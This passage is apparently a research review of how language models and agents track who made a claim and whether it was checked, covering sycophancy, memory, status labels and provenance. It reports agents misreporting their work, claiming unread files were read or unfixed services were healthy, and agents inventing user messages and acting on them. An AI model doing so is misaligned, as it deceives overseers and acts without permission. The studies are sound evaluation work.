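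Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models on two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. Normal behaviour returned in only two or three of them when the user retracted the earlier claim, told the model to ignore it or asked the model to verify the answer. Deleting the exchange restored normal behaviour in all 14, as expected, since the conversation was then close to a clean one. But the deletion removed both the user's pressure and the model's concessions, so this result can't separate their effects.

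A better test would keep the user's messages and change only the concession. Li and colleagues used this method when they replaced a model's replies with "Acknowledged", but in their tasks the user was supplying real requirements. For the hall example, the test needs four versions of turn 3, each followed by the same question about ticket prices. The percentages are invented to show how to read the result.

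| User's message at turn 3 | Model's reply | Final answers that use 400 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's 400" | "You're right, the hall seats 400" | 60% |
| "I'm sure it's 400" | "Acknowledged" | 35% |
| A neutral message | "The hall seats 400" | 40% |
| A neutral message | "Acknowledged" | 10% |

With these numbers, the concession adds 25 percentage points when the user has made the claim, and the user's claim adds 25 points when the model hasn't conceded. If removing the concession left the rate unchanged, the model would be following the user's assertion directly. If removing it lowered the rate to 10%, the effect would come entirely from the model's own words.

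The model would have to write its later replies afresh in each version, because a budget at turn 5 that mentions 400 would bring the claim back. "Acknowledged" could also read as agreement, so "I can't confirm that" would be a useful alternative. The test should also include users who are right, because removing a concession based on good testimony would make the model's answers worse.

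## Telling who said a claim and whether it was checked

To discount a claim it once conceded to please the user, a model has to see that the claim has no better support. That requires knowing who made the claim, how they arrived at it, and whether any check of it still holds. A model can know one of these without the others. In the original hall example, where the 400 came from the model's memory, the right answers on these three points at turn 12 are as follows.

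| Claim | Who made it | How they arrived at it | Does a check still support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall seats 400 | The model, turn 2 | Trained knowledge | No, and the venue's page contradicts it |
| Catering costs £12,000 | The model, turn 5 | 400 × £30 | The multiplication is right, but the 400 has no support |
| The hall seats 340 | The venue, on a page the user pasted at turn 9 | The venue's knowledge of its own hall | Yes, for the layout on the page |

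The role markers give most of the second column but little of the third. The last column can change even if the earlier transcript doesn't. For example, if the user decides at turn 13 to seat guests at round tables, the room's capacity with rows of chairs no longer shows how many people will fit.

### How people tell memory from imagination

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring, which means distinguishing memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. People do this when they decide whether they took their medicine or only thought about taking it. Johnson and her colleagues later made it part of a broader theory of source monitoring, which covers any judgment about where information came from.

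Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that a memory usually has no label identifying its source, so people infer the source from other features. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and places, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. The two kinds overlap, since a dream can be more vivid than an ordinary afternoon, so the same kind of inference produces both right and wrong answers.

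Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested 45 people with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either saw or heard both words, or had to supply the second themselves. Later they saw or heard one word and were asked whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it or never met the pair. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. This may be because people expect to remember the effort of making something up, and when they don't, they assume the word came from outside.

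A transcript has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It labels every speaker, but it often has no record of the work behind a statement, especially once software has removed the model's reasoning.

### The user's words and the model's own

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the word-pair test for six open models: two versions each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, plus Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model. In half of the trials, the user supplied both words and the model copied the second; in the rest, the model saw only the first word and made up the second. The model then had to say whether the second word was external (supplied by the user) or internal (made up by the model), and how confident it was.

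When the question came immediately, every model recognized 100% of its own words, partly because the models tended to answer "internal", meaning the word was their own. When the steps came in separate messages, Gemma 3 12B recognized only 47.9% of the user's words, about chance, while Llama 3.3 recognized all of them. Some errors began earlier, when a model failed to copy the user's word. With all the steps in one message, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63.2% of the trials where it was supposed to copy the user's, and "internal" was arguably the right answer for those words.

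In the delayed test, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before they answered any questions about sources. In half of the runs, they were also told at each step whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Delayed test | Words from the user | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3 | 38.5 | 57.4 |
| With feedback | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

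A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on the user's words, 0% on its own and 50% on average. The average without feedback was not much higher, so most of the gap between 76.3% and 38.5% came from a preference for one answer. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs without feedback.

Feedback removed that preference on average, but it didn't make the models better at telling the two kinds of word apart. To measure that ability separately, Ranjan and colleagues use a standard statistic from psychology:

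d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of user's words called "internal")

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word, d′ is zero, whichever answer it prefers. Without feedback, most of the models were close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 in the shorter test. A model with that score and no preference for either answer would get about 84% of each kind right.

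Feedback raised Llama's score to 2.28 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95. A negative score means Gemma could tell the words apart to some extent but reversed the answers. The models' confidence was little help in spotting errors. With feedback in the shorter test, Llama's right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in only 34% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

The delayed test was harder than it sounds because the model had copied the user's words into its own turns. The user's words and the model's own words therefore both appeared under the assistant marker, and to tell them apart the model had to find an earlier user message containing the same word. Real dialogues have a similar problem when a user and a model repeat each other's figures. But an isolated word gives fewer clues to its source than a sentence about a hall, and these older models do not reason before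 answering, whereas a current model could search the transcript first. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default, so some of the relevant messages would have been missing if the longer conversations did not fit.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that models infer a passage's role from its style as well as from the markers.

Users have reported that newer systems also confuse who said what. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude found five, then produced a message saying that they were intentional and asking for the article to be published, and published it with the errors. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied that the message had come from him. His follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), argues that this fault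 is different from hallucination. On the forum LessWrong, Young describes Claude Code inventing messages from a human while it monitored training runs, then changing its behaviour to follow them.

These reports don't show how common the problem is, or whether the model or the software that labels the messages causes it. But a model that mistakes its own text for the user's will treat its guesses as evidence from the user, and may also treat them as permission to act.

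### What the agent did and what it reported

An agent can correctly attribute the claim "all tests pass" to itself and still be wrong about whether it ran the tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' accounts of their work with their tool-call records. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

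Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the unread files. The combined rate ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in easier work. The results don't show whether the agents failed to notice the unread files or noticed and left them out, because nobody asked them afterwards to go through the files one by one.

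*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. It also classified 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected. Most overstated what the work had achieved, but 12 attached a real result to the wrong version of the work. In one case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the version without the fix.

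The same study tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a current model, could find unfaithful claims when given the reports and the full record of the work that preceded them.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| Guided by the categories of error | 87.0% | 90.9% |

A strong model therefore missed two in five of these claims when it got only a general request, though it could have caught most of them. It was reviewing finished reports from other sessions, so the blind spot for errors in its own turns shouldn't have affected the result. Some disagreements were about how much evidence a claim needs. One agent reported that installing a package created a certain file. The annotators accepted this because installation normally does so, but the guided method flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

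Someone who reads the record carefully can still be misled if a tool's limits aren't disclosed. Suppose a search tool returns at most 20 documents and doesn't mention this. An agent that receives 20 may report 20 as the total, and a reviewer who sees the same output has no reason to object. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool outputs that disclosed such limits with outputs that didn't. When the limits were disclosed, agents overclaimed much less, except in cases about provenance, and models acting as reviewers reversed most of their judgments.

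### Answering without using the tool

Models sometimes answer even when the record makes it plain that nobody has checked something. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with small tables in which one value was missing. Suppose a user wants the only hall with both a kitchen and step-free access. Hall A has both. Hall B has a kitchen, but its access value is missing. The answer is A if B lacks step-free access, but if B has it, both halls qualify and there is no single answer. The prompt defined a missing value as unknown, not false, and the model could look it up with one tool call.

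A program tried every possibility for the missing value. If the right answer depended on that value, any definite answer given without looking the value up counted as unsupported, even if it was correct. Qwen3 32B gave such answers in 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%). In one case, its reasoning included the point that the missing value could change the result, but the model then treated the value as a no.

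Bronder replayed each of the 33 conversations from the unsupported answer, adding a tool result that differed between versions by a single character.

| Tool result | What Qwen did |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A value that supported its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No value | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

Another conversation turn did not help without new evidence. In a separate test of 64 cases, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, 10 wrong and 11 right by luck. When a program looked up the missing value in those 21 cases, Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. Intervening only on the wrong answers would have required having the correct answers in advance.

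Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its first responses. This was always the right choice because every table lacked a value the model needed, so Gemma may have recognized the gap or may simply call a tool whenever it has one. Qwen gave unsupported answers to 31 prompts, but for 29 of them it did so on only one of two attempts. The method for detecting these answers requires listing every value that could fill the gap, which is seldom possible in an ordinary conversation.

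### Which old claims to check again

An agent that inherits notes from earlier sessions may not have time to check them all. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to its source record, and let them open two of the records before making a business decision. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the company was not to use it again. In some versions, a newer record had lifted the ban, but the memory remained unchanged. The agents could see where the ban came from, but to find out whether it still applied, they had to open the source record, which would also show them the newer one.

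Six Claude and GPT models opened that record in 20.1% of runs, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked two records at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral text, the models opened the record in 66.9% of runs. The experiment doesn't show why, but a firm prohibition may make the question look settled.

When the ban was out of date, 77.3% of decisions still followed it, nearly always because the agent hadn't opened the record. The agent followed the old ban in 116 of the 118 runs where it skipped the record, and followed the new one in all 32 runs where it opened it. Giving agents this record in place of one of their two choices cut outdated decisions to 3.3%. Ten more models, mostly from other companies, followed the old ban in 63% of runs when they chose for themselves.

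That fix relied on knowing in advance which record was critical. A more practical fix was a one-sentence instruction telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an option they are considering. In a test with three such memories, one of them out of date, the instruction raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory made little difference. The instruction suited this test because the outdated memory ruled out the most tempting option. It might direct checks to the wrong memories if the outdated one were encouraging, such as "the hall seats 400". The neglect also disappeared when agents had more checks. With four checks for six memories, they opened the critical record 88.7% of the time.

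### Checking more when more is at stake

Which memories an agent checks can also depend on what it is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for some printed documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A score based on the memory alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the memory is the same in both. Johnson and Mitchell note that people also examine a memory's source more carefully when a mistake would be serious.

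The proposed rule compares the expected costs of acting now, checking first and holding off. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, θ the cost of acting on it if it is false, κ the cost of holding off, c the cost of a check and r the probability that the check gives the right result. Then

cost of acting now = pθ

cost of holding off = κ

cost of checking first = c + the expected cost of the better choice after the result

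Suppose there is a 10% chance that the venue's figure of 340 is out of date. A phone call to the venue costs £5 of someone's time and gives the right result 95% of the time. Holding off costs £50. The probability that the call confirms 340 is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

After a confirmation, the chance that the figure is wrong falls to 0.005 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.6%. After a contradiction it rises to 0.095 ÷ 0.14, or about 68%. For an order of meals that would waste £1,800 if the figure were wrong, the user should go ahead after a confirmation, at an expected cost of about £10.47, and hold off after a contradiction. Checking first therefore costs

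£5 + 0.86 × £10.47 + 0.14 × £50 ≈ £21

The best choice changes with the stakes, though the claim and the evidence for it stay the same.

| Action | Cost if 340 is wrong | Act now | Check first | Hold off | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a seating plan | £100 | £10 | £12.50 | £50 | Act now |
| Order the meals | £1,800 | £180 | £21 | £50 | Check first |
| Sign a contract with no way out | £10,000 | £1,000 | £55 | £50 | Hold off |

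With these numbers, checking is the cheapest choice when a mistake would cost between about £126 and £7,600. At £10,000, calling the venue isn't worthwhile because it can't change the decision. Even if the venue confirmed the figure, the remaining 0.6% chance of error would cost £58 on average, more than the £50 for holding off. A check that was always right would cost only £10 in total at any of the higher stakes, so the solution for the contract would be a more reliable check.

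Wang and colleagues built a system around this rule and tested it on simulated tasks with altered facts. The system used 33.9% fewer resources on checks than a fixed checking policy with the same information, and approved 44.2% of proposed actions, compared with 38.8% for the fixed policy. Neither approved a harmful action. A policy of running every available check approved 62.7% of proposed actions, including some harmful ones.

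In ordinary use, p is hard to estimate. The system learned its estimates from training examples and used the model's stated confidence as only one of several clues. A chat model assessing its own "400" has no such training data. New evidence doesn't always settle the matter either. Nakayashiki's archive clearly labelled the current record, but Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark of invalidated memories on which the best model reached only 55.2% accuracy, even when given the updated evidence.

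### A direct test

There appears to be no published test in which a model reviews a dialogue and lists which claims have passed a check. The guided search for unfaithful reports is close, but it looks for false and exaggerated claims in a single report. *VISTA* (2025) describes an outside evaluator that follows a dialogue turn by turn, marks a claim as verified only if the supplied sources directly support it, and carries verified claims forward to later turns. The evaluator does not ask the model that took part in the dialogue which claims it thinks have been checked.

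Researchers could test this directly by writing dialogues in which they control the history of every claim. Some true claims would have to be unchecked, and some false claims would have to have passed a check. Otherwise a model could do well just by knowing the subject. Some hedged claims should also have good support, and some firm ones should have none. A few dialogues should include "I confirmed this" without a tool call behind it, and others should include a real check of an earlier version.

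At the end, the model would receive a list of claims. For each one, it would answer the three questions from the hall table and cite the passage that supports its answer. "The record doesn't show this" must be an option, since it is the right answer when software has cleared a tool result. A second version could ask the model to find the claims itself, to test whether it misses any.

The score needs separate rates for checked and unchecked claims, because a model that favors one answer can do very well on half the questions, as the word-pair test showed. Suppose 10 of 20 claims have passed a check. A model that marks 9 of those 10 as checked seems reliable, but if it also marks 6 of the 10 unchecked claims as checked, only 9 of the 15 claims it marked, or 60%, have passed.

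Repeating the test in a new session, with the model's turns attributed to someone else, would show whether the model answers differently when the claims are its own. The test should also include a task that depends on the claims, because a model in the hall example could correctly list 400 as unchecked and still use it to set the ticket price.

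## Marking claims as checked or unchecked

The simplest way to help models and readers tell checked claims from unchecked ones is to label each claim with its source and a status such as observed, inferred, reported, verified or contradicted. The model or the software around it can add these labels. This is a basic form of claim-level provenance, which means recording each claim's source, the checks it has passed and the claims it depends on.

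"Observed", "inferred" and "reported" describe how a claim arose, while "verified" and "contradicted" describe the result of checking it, so the record needs separate fields for origin and check result. It also needs a label, such as "recalled", for claims that the model produced from its weights. With these labels, the three claims in the hall example would look like this at turn 12.

| Turn | Claim | Source | How it arrived | Status |
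|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The hall seats 400 | The model | Recalled | Contradicted at turn 9 |
| 5 | Catering costs £12,000 | The model | Inferred | Unverified |
| 9 | The hall seats 340 | The venue's page | Reported | Verified for the layout on the page |

At turn 5, the 400-seat figure would have been labelled "unverified", giving the model a reason to look it up or to write "if the hall seats 400" above its budget. At turn 12, the labels would have ruled out the figure, but they wouldn't have shown that the £12,000 depended on it, because that requires links between claims.

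### A promotion that someone later reversed

Labels help only if models act on them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested whether they do, using an agent that controls access to a company's files. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent can grant, deny or escalate each request from a fictional employee called Alice, where escalating means declining to decide.

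In the most ordinary case, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice has become an admin, and unrelated messages follow. The company later reverses the promotion, so her true clearance is viewer. Kwon gave such conversations to Mem0 and LangMem, two tools that use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those facts to decide 16 requests.

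Both tools recorded the reversal when the conversation included it, and Claude wrongly granted no requests. When the reversal happened in a session the tools didn't receive, both still listed Alice as an admin, and Claude wrongly granted 11 requests with Mem0's facts and 12 with LangMem's.

The tools never received the change, so they couldn't have recorded it, and a lost hedge doesn't explain these errors. A date would have helped more than a hedge. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but Mem0 kept an approximate date for the promotion. LangMem kept only "last week", which is misleading a month later.

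Memory tools can still lose hedges, though. Zep, which stores facts as a graph, turned "rumor has it" into a plain fact in 11 of 12 attempts, but never did so with "probably an admin" in 12 attempts. In all 12 cases, it also dropped the name of whoever had made a claim, although it kept the original message alongside. Mem0 stored at least four of five remarks as plain facts with each of the four models used to rewrite them. This is weaker evidence about hedges, because remarks such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" were informal but not uncertain.

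### Wording and source

Kwon put one sentence about Alice straight into the prompt and varied its wording to find out what the agent responds to. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted. Models that accepted the claim granted everything an admin could open and refused the rest, so they wrongly granted 81% of the requests in this mix.

| Sentence in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
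|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, stated by a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most hedges sharply reduced the models' reliance on the claim, while the stated source clearly affected only Haiku. The common hedge "reportedly" had almost no effect, and four of the five models granted as many requests when told "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when told flatly that she was one.

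A general bias towards granting requests doesn't explain the pattern. When Alice really was an admin and the prompt called her a viewer, the three models in that test wrongly denied every legitimate request. When the prompt instead called her "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama stopped doing this, but GPT-4o mini still denied every legitimate request.

The models may still take sources into account. Each request is either granted or refused, so a model might trust the system of record more than a user and still grant the request in both cases. The models' explanations support this reading for Sonnet. When it granted requests based on claims marked "reportedly", it noted the weakness of the claim in 18 of 19 explanations. A keyword search found no such notes in the explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama.

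A second task, in which an agent approves expenses against a remaining budget, is closer to the hall example because the claim is a number. Giving a source for the budget figure again made no difference. When the figure was too high, all five models wrongly approved 38% of expenses with or without a source. "Probably around" was a much weaker hedge here. It lowered the rate only to 33% for Sonnet and not at all for GPT-4o mini or Qwen, whereas a note that nobody had reconciled the figure lowered it to between 0% and 5%. "The hall seats probably around 400" may therefore offer less protection than "nobody has checked this figure".

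More capable models responded more to hedges. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 0% of requests after "probably", "may" or "might", and only 5% after hearsay such as "reportedly". It is already an older model, so current models may do even better.

Exact wording matters in other tasks too. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gave ten models statements such as "I suppose that X" and asked whether the user supposed X. The correct answer was always yes, even when X was false. Depending on the verb, accuracy ranged from 50 percentage points higher when X was true to 14 points higher when X was false. Developers should therefore test the exact wording of their labels on the model that will read them.

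### A tag beside the claim

A status label usually sits next to a claim without changing its wording. Kwon tested such a label by adding a note that the stored clearance was an old record nobody had reconciled. The clearance was wrong in one test and correct in another, where the agent should simply have decided.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, "unverified" tag | Needless escalations of a correct record, "unverified" tag |
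|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag worked well for Sonnet, fairly well for Haiku and hardly at all for the others. But caution also led the two Claude models to decline many decisions they could have got right. This is unavoidable when a model has only the tag to go on, because unchecked claims carry the same tag whether they are true or false.

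The weak results for GPT-4o mini and Qwen are hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where "recorded but never verified" stopped all their wrong grants. Kwon's explanation is that a tag beside a firm statement leaves the statement firm, so the doubt has to be part of the claim itself. But these two models wrongly granted only 27% of requests with wordings such as "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified", which also add a tag to a firm statement. The difference may come from the wording of the tag as much as from its position.

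Kwon also tried telling the agent directly that the record was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. This stopped all the wrong grants, but it also made every model escalate every request when the record was correct. The record was the agent's only information about Alice's clearance, so the models were following the instruction.

When the agent could also see a staff directory with Alice's real clearance, the three models tested made no wrong grants, escalated nothing, and still granted the requests she was entitled to make. The directory also prevented errors when the prompt stated the false record as plain fact. An "unverified" tag is therefore most useful as a reason to check another source. This was easy in the experiment because the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative, but there is no such assurance about the venue's page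 in the hall example.

Most of these tests used 15 or fewer hand-built scenarios, with software settings that made each model's answers repeatable. The percentages describe those scenarios and don't measure how often such errors happen in real use.

### Writing the hedge into the record

Kwon prefers to preserve doubt when the record is first made. Memory tools are usually told to write short facts that a later agent can rely on. Kwon also requires the tool to keep any hedge, attribution or date, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

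When the claim was hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Claims that the user had stated firmly and with authority stayed firm, and the agent acted on them correctly. The rewriting model still dropped some hedges. The same line could go into the instructions for summarizing a long conversation, which often leave out where a fact came from.

It would not have helped with "The hall seats 400", because the model never hedged that claim in the first place.

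### Keeping pending claims away from the facts

Software can also store claims separately by status, so that nobody has to notice a word in the text to know whether a claim has been checked. In *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) give an agent three stores: accepted facts, claims awaiting verification, and a history of superseded and rejected claims. When new information arrives, a model chooses one of five actions and ordinary software carries it out.

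| Action | What happens to the new claim | What happens to the existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Accepted | Nothing |
| Revise | Accepted | Moves to history |
| Ignore | Discarded | Nothing |
| Reject | Goes to history, marked as rejected | Nothing |
| Defer | Waits among the pending claims | Nothing |

The model should defer judgment on the unsupported 400 at turn 2. If it accepts 400 anyway, it should revise at turn 9 by accepting 340 and moving 400 to the history.

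Ignoring a claim and deferring it both leave the accepted facts as they were, so a test that only asks the agent questions may not tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues therefore train their system, MemTact, by running all five actions on the same starting memory and comparing each result with the correct one:

score = 0.55 × match of accepted facts + 0.25 × match of pending claims + 0.20 × match of history

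Each match runs from 0 to 1. An action that gets the pending store completely wrong and the other two right scores 0.75, and training favours actions with higher scores.

The researchers compared MemTact with five other memory systems on 542 test updates, and then on sequences of 200 updates in which each system kept working from its own memory.

| Measure | MemTact | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
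| Entire memory correct after one update | 66.4% | 54.8–63.5% |
| Newly accepted records that did not belong there | 25.3% | 28.4–34.3% |
| Entire memory correct after 200 updates | 14.8% | 4.8–10.3% |

Even the best system was wrong about a quarter of the records it newly accepted. The figure after 200 updates is a strict measure because one uncorrected mistake spoils every later comparison. MemTact also handled 54.5% of rejected claims correctly, only slightly more than the next best system's 53.5%.

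All six systems used the same three stores and the same five actions, so the comparison shows how well each one sorts claims, but not whether sorting beats keeping a single list. The closest evidence on that question comes from a version of MemTact that chose its actions without seeing the pending claims or the history. Its memory was correct after 65.3% of updates, about one percentage point lower than with the full version.

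Deferring seems hard to learn from examples in other datasets. Another test used a dataset left out of training, in which the right action for every claim was to defer. MemTact produced a correct memory 54.4% of the time, and the other systems did so 18% to 41% of the time.

### Limits on what an agent may assert

A model can have a well-kept memory and still state something that isn't in it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a check on the agent's replies. The check covers claims about the agent itself, its user and the relationships between them. It would cover "You told me the hall seats 400" but not "The hall seats 400."

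Every stored item has a type, which limits what it can become. Observed events and attributed reports have a known origin. Interpretations and recorded beliefs must include a list of their sources. The lowest group contains unverified search results, hypotheses and claims the model produced from its weights. Nothing derived from this group can become an observation or a report, however many times the agent summarizes it. For example, a claim recalled from the model's weights could become a hypothesis, but not a record of something the user said.

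The design also guards against double counting. Let R(u) be the set of original sources to which record u traces back. Two records u and v count as independent only if both sets contain something and they have no member in common:

R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Three summaries of one conversation therefore count as one source. The rule works only if the software recorded the connection, so a user's repetition of the model's own "400" would still count as a separate source.

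Before a reply goes out, software splits it into claims, looks each one up and marks it "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable". It also flags claims that are out of date, in conflict with others or confidential. The agent has to revise or qualify any claim that fails the check.

He and Yu wrote 24 test cases, 19 of which contained a claim the agent should not make without qualification. Examples include a permission that had expired and a preference that the user had since changed. The typed design blocked 17 of these claims, qualified the other two and let through the legitimate claims in the other five cases. A simpler rule that checked only source tags released 18 of the 19, because a tag doesn't show that two records share an origin or that a newer record has replaced an older one.

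This test checks that the program follows its own rules, without involving a language model. The cases were supplied as structured data, so the test skipped the difficult step of finding claims in ordinary prose. He and Yu say that presuppositions and compound sentences can cause errors in that step. A typical problem is "Since your hall seats 400, you'll need more tables," which presents the hall's capacity as background.

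### Passing the record along a chain

A label also has to stay with its claim when the claim is copied. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. In one condition, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent received a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and a history of how the claim had passed between agents.

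The table shows the results after the fifth agent. An addition is a detail that neither the original claim nor the evidence supports.

| Measure | Same model, text only | Same model, with records | Five models, text only | Five models, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with the same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Share of details that were additions | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

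The improvement is large, but status labels may not be the cause. Agents with a record had a separate field for the claim and could copy it word for word, whereas the others had to write a summary. A third condition with a claim field but no information about the claim's source or status would distinguish between the two explanations.

To find out whether the record itself survived, Cao and Dou calculated a provenance preservation rate for each stage:

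rate = outputs that passed all five checks ÷ outputs tested

An output passed if it was in the right format and contained a claim, its support status, source and evidence each matched what the agent had received, and its history fit the current stage. When one model filled all five positions, between 84.3% and 93.6% of outputs passed. In the mixed chain, only 64.6% passed at the fourth stage, which Mistral 7B filled, compared with at least 99.7% at each of the other four.

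The fifth agent then scored 99.9%. The test compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, so the fifth agent could score high without repairing the earlier damage. At most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have passed at every stage.

None of the agents checked any facts, although their instructions asked for a "verified summary". A record marked "The hall seats 400, unsupported" could pass all five checks at every stage and still be false. The study also didn't test whether the last agent relied less on a claim because of its status, which Kwon's experiments measured.

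### Who writes the label

How far to trust a label depends on how it was made. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three origins in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. Software can log an event, such as opening a web page, as it happens. A person or another model can infer a connection afterwards by reading the material. The weakest evidence is a connection the agent declares itself, for example by adding a citation.

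A cited source may not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose the model writes "The hall seats 400" and cites the venue's page, which gives 340. The log correctly shows that the model opened the page, and the page is about the right hall, but it contradicts the claim. Wang and colleagues argue that a log, however detailed, cannot settle whether a source supports a claim, because that depends on what both of them mean. A reader can settle it by reading the source and the claim together.

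*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the model label its sentences as it answers questions about images with the help of tools. To each sentence, the model attaches the tool call it relied on, the relevant piece of the result, and the sentence's relation to that result (quotation, compression or inference). In the hall example, "The hall seats 340" would be a quotation from the page, a one-line account of the page's seating plans would be a compression, and "Catering will cost £10,200" would be an inference.

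A checker then asks whether the tool call exists, whether the cited material is really in its result and whether that material supports the sentence in the stated way. Each check gives 1 or 0, and training multiplies them all together:

reward = answer correct × every record valid × (basic reward + bonus for citing more of the tool calls)

One invented source therefore reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero.

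The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 2,550 questions. With ordinary training on tool use, it answered 70.9% correctly. Training on examples with source records raised this to 73.6%. Adding the reward raised accuracy to 78.2% and the share of traceable answers from 77.5% to 93.6%. The final model also made 30% fewer tool calls than the ordinarily trained one. Removing the part of the reward for valid records lowered accuracy to 74.6%, so the gain didn't come only from extra training.

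A language model did some of the checking, so these figures include its mistakes. Yu and colleagues also point out that a valid record doesn't prove the model used the evidence, since it could have produced the answer without it and then found a matching source. A bigger limitation for ordinary chats is that every sentence must cite a tool result, so the format has no honest label for a claim recalled from training. A model would have to leave out the 400 or invent a source for it.

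The alternative is to extract claims later and have a model or a fixed rule assign their status. The rule in *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), for instance, counts a news claim as established only if two independent publishing groups have reported it. Later extraction works with any model and can take new evidence into account. But it can only use what the transcript still contains, so it should run before software clears old tool results and reasoning. The memory tools in Kwon's tests also extracted claims later and dropped some of the hedges and sources needed for labeling.

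Wang and colleagues reviewed seven existing memory systems and found that none fully supports either handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence. They rated the systems themselves, without a second independent rater.

### When a guess carries a "verified" label

One objection to labels is that a model may get them wrong. A guess labeled "verified" could do more harm than an unlabeled one, because it discourages people from checking. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents often made this mistake, claiming to have read files they hadn't opened.

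With some models, a false label would do little additional harm. In Kwon's experiments, the models acted on a false clearance marked "Verified by IT" about as readily as on a bare statement, since the bare statement already had nearly full effect. The risk is greater with models that respond to hedges, because a wrong label could change "probably 400" to "400, verified" and remove the caution that would have protected the user. Yu and colleagues warn that people who read the record may also trust it too much.

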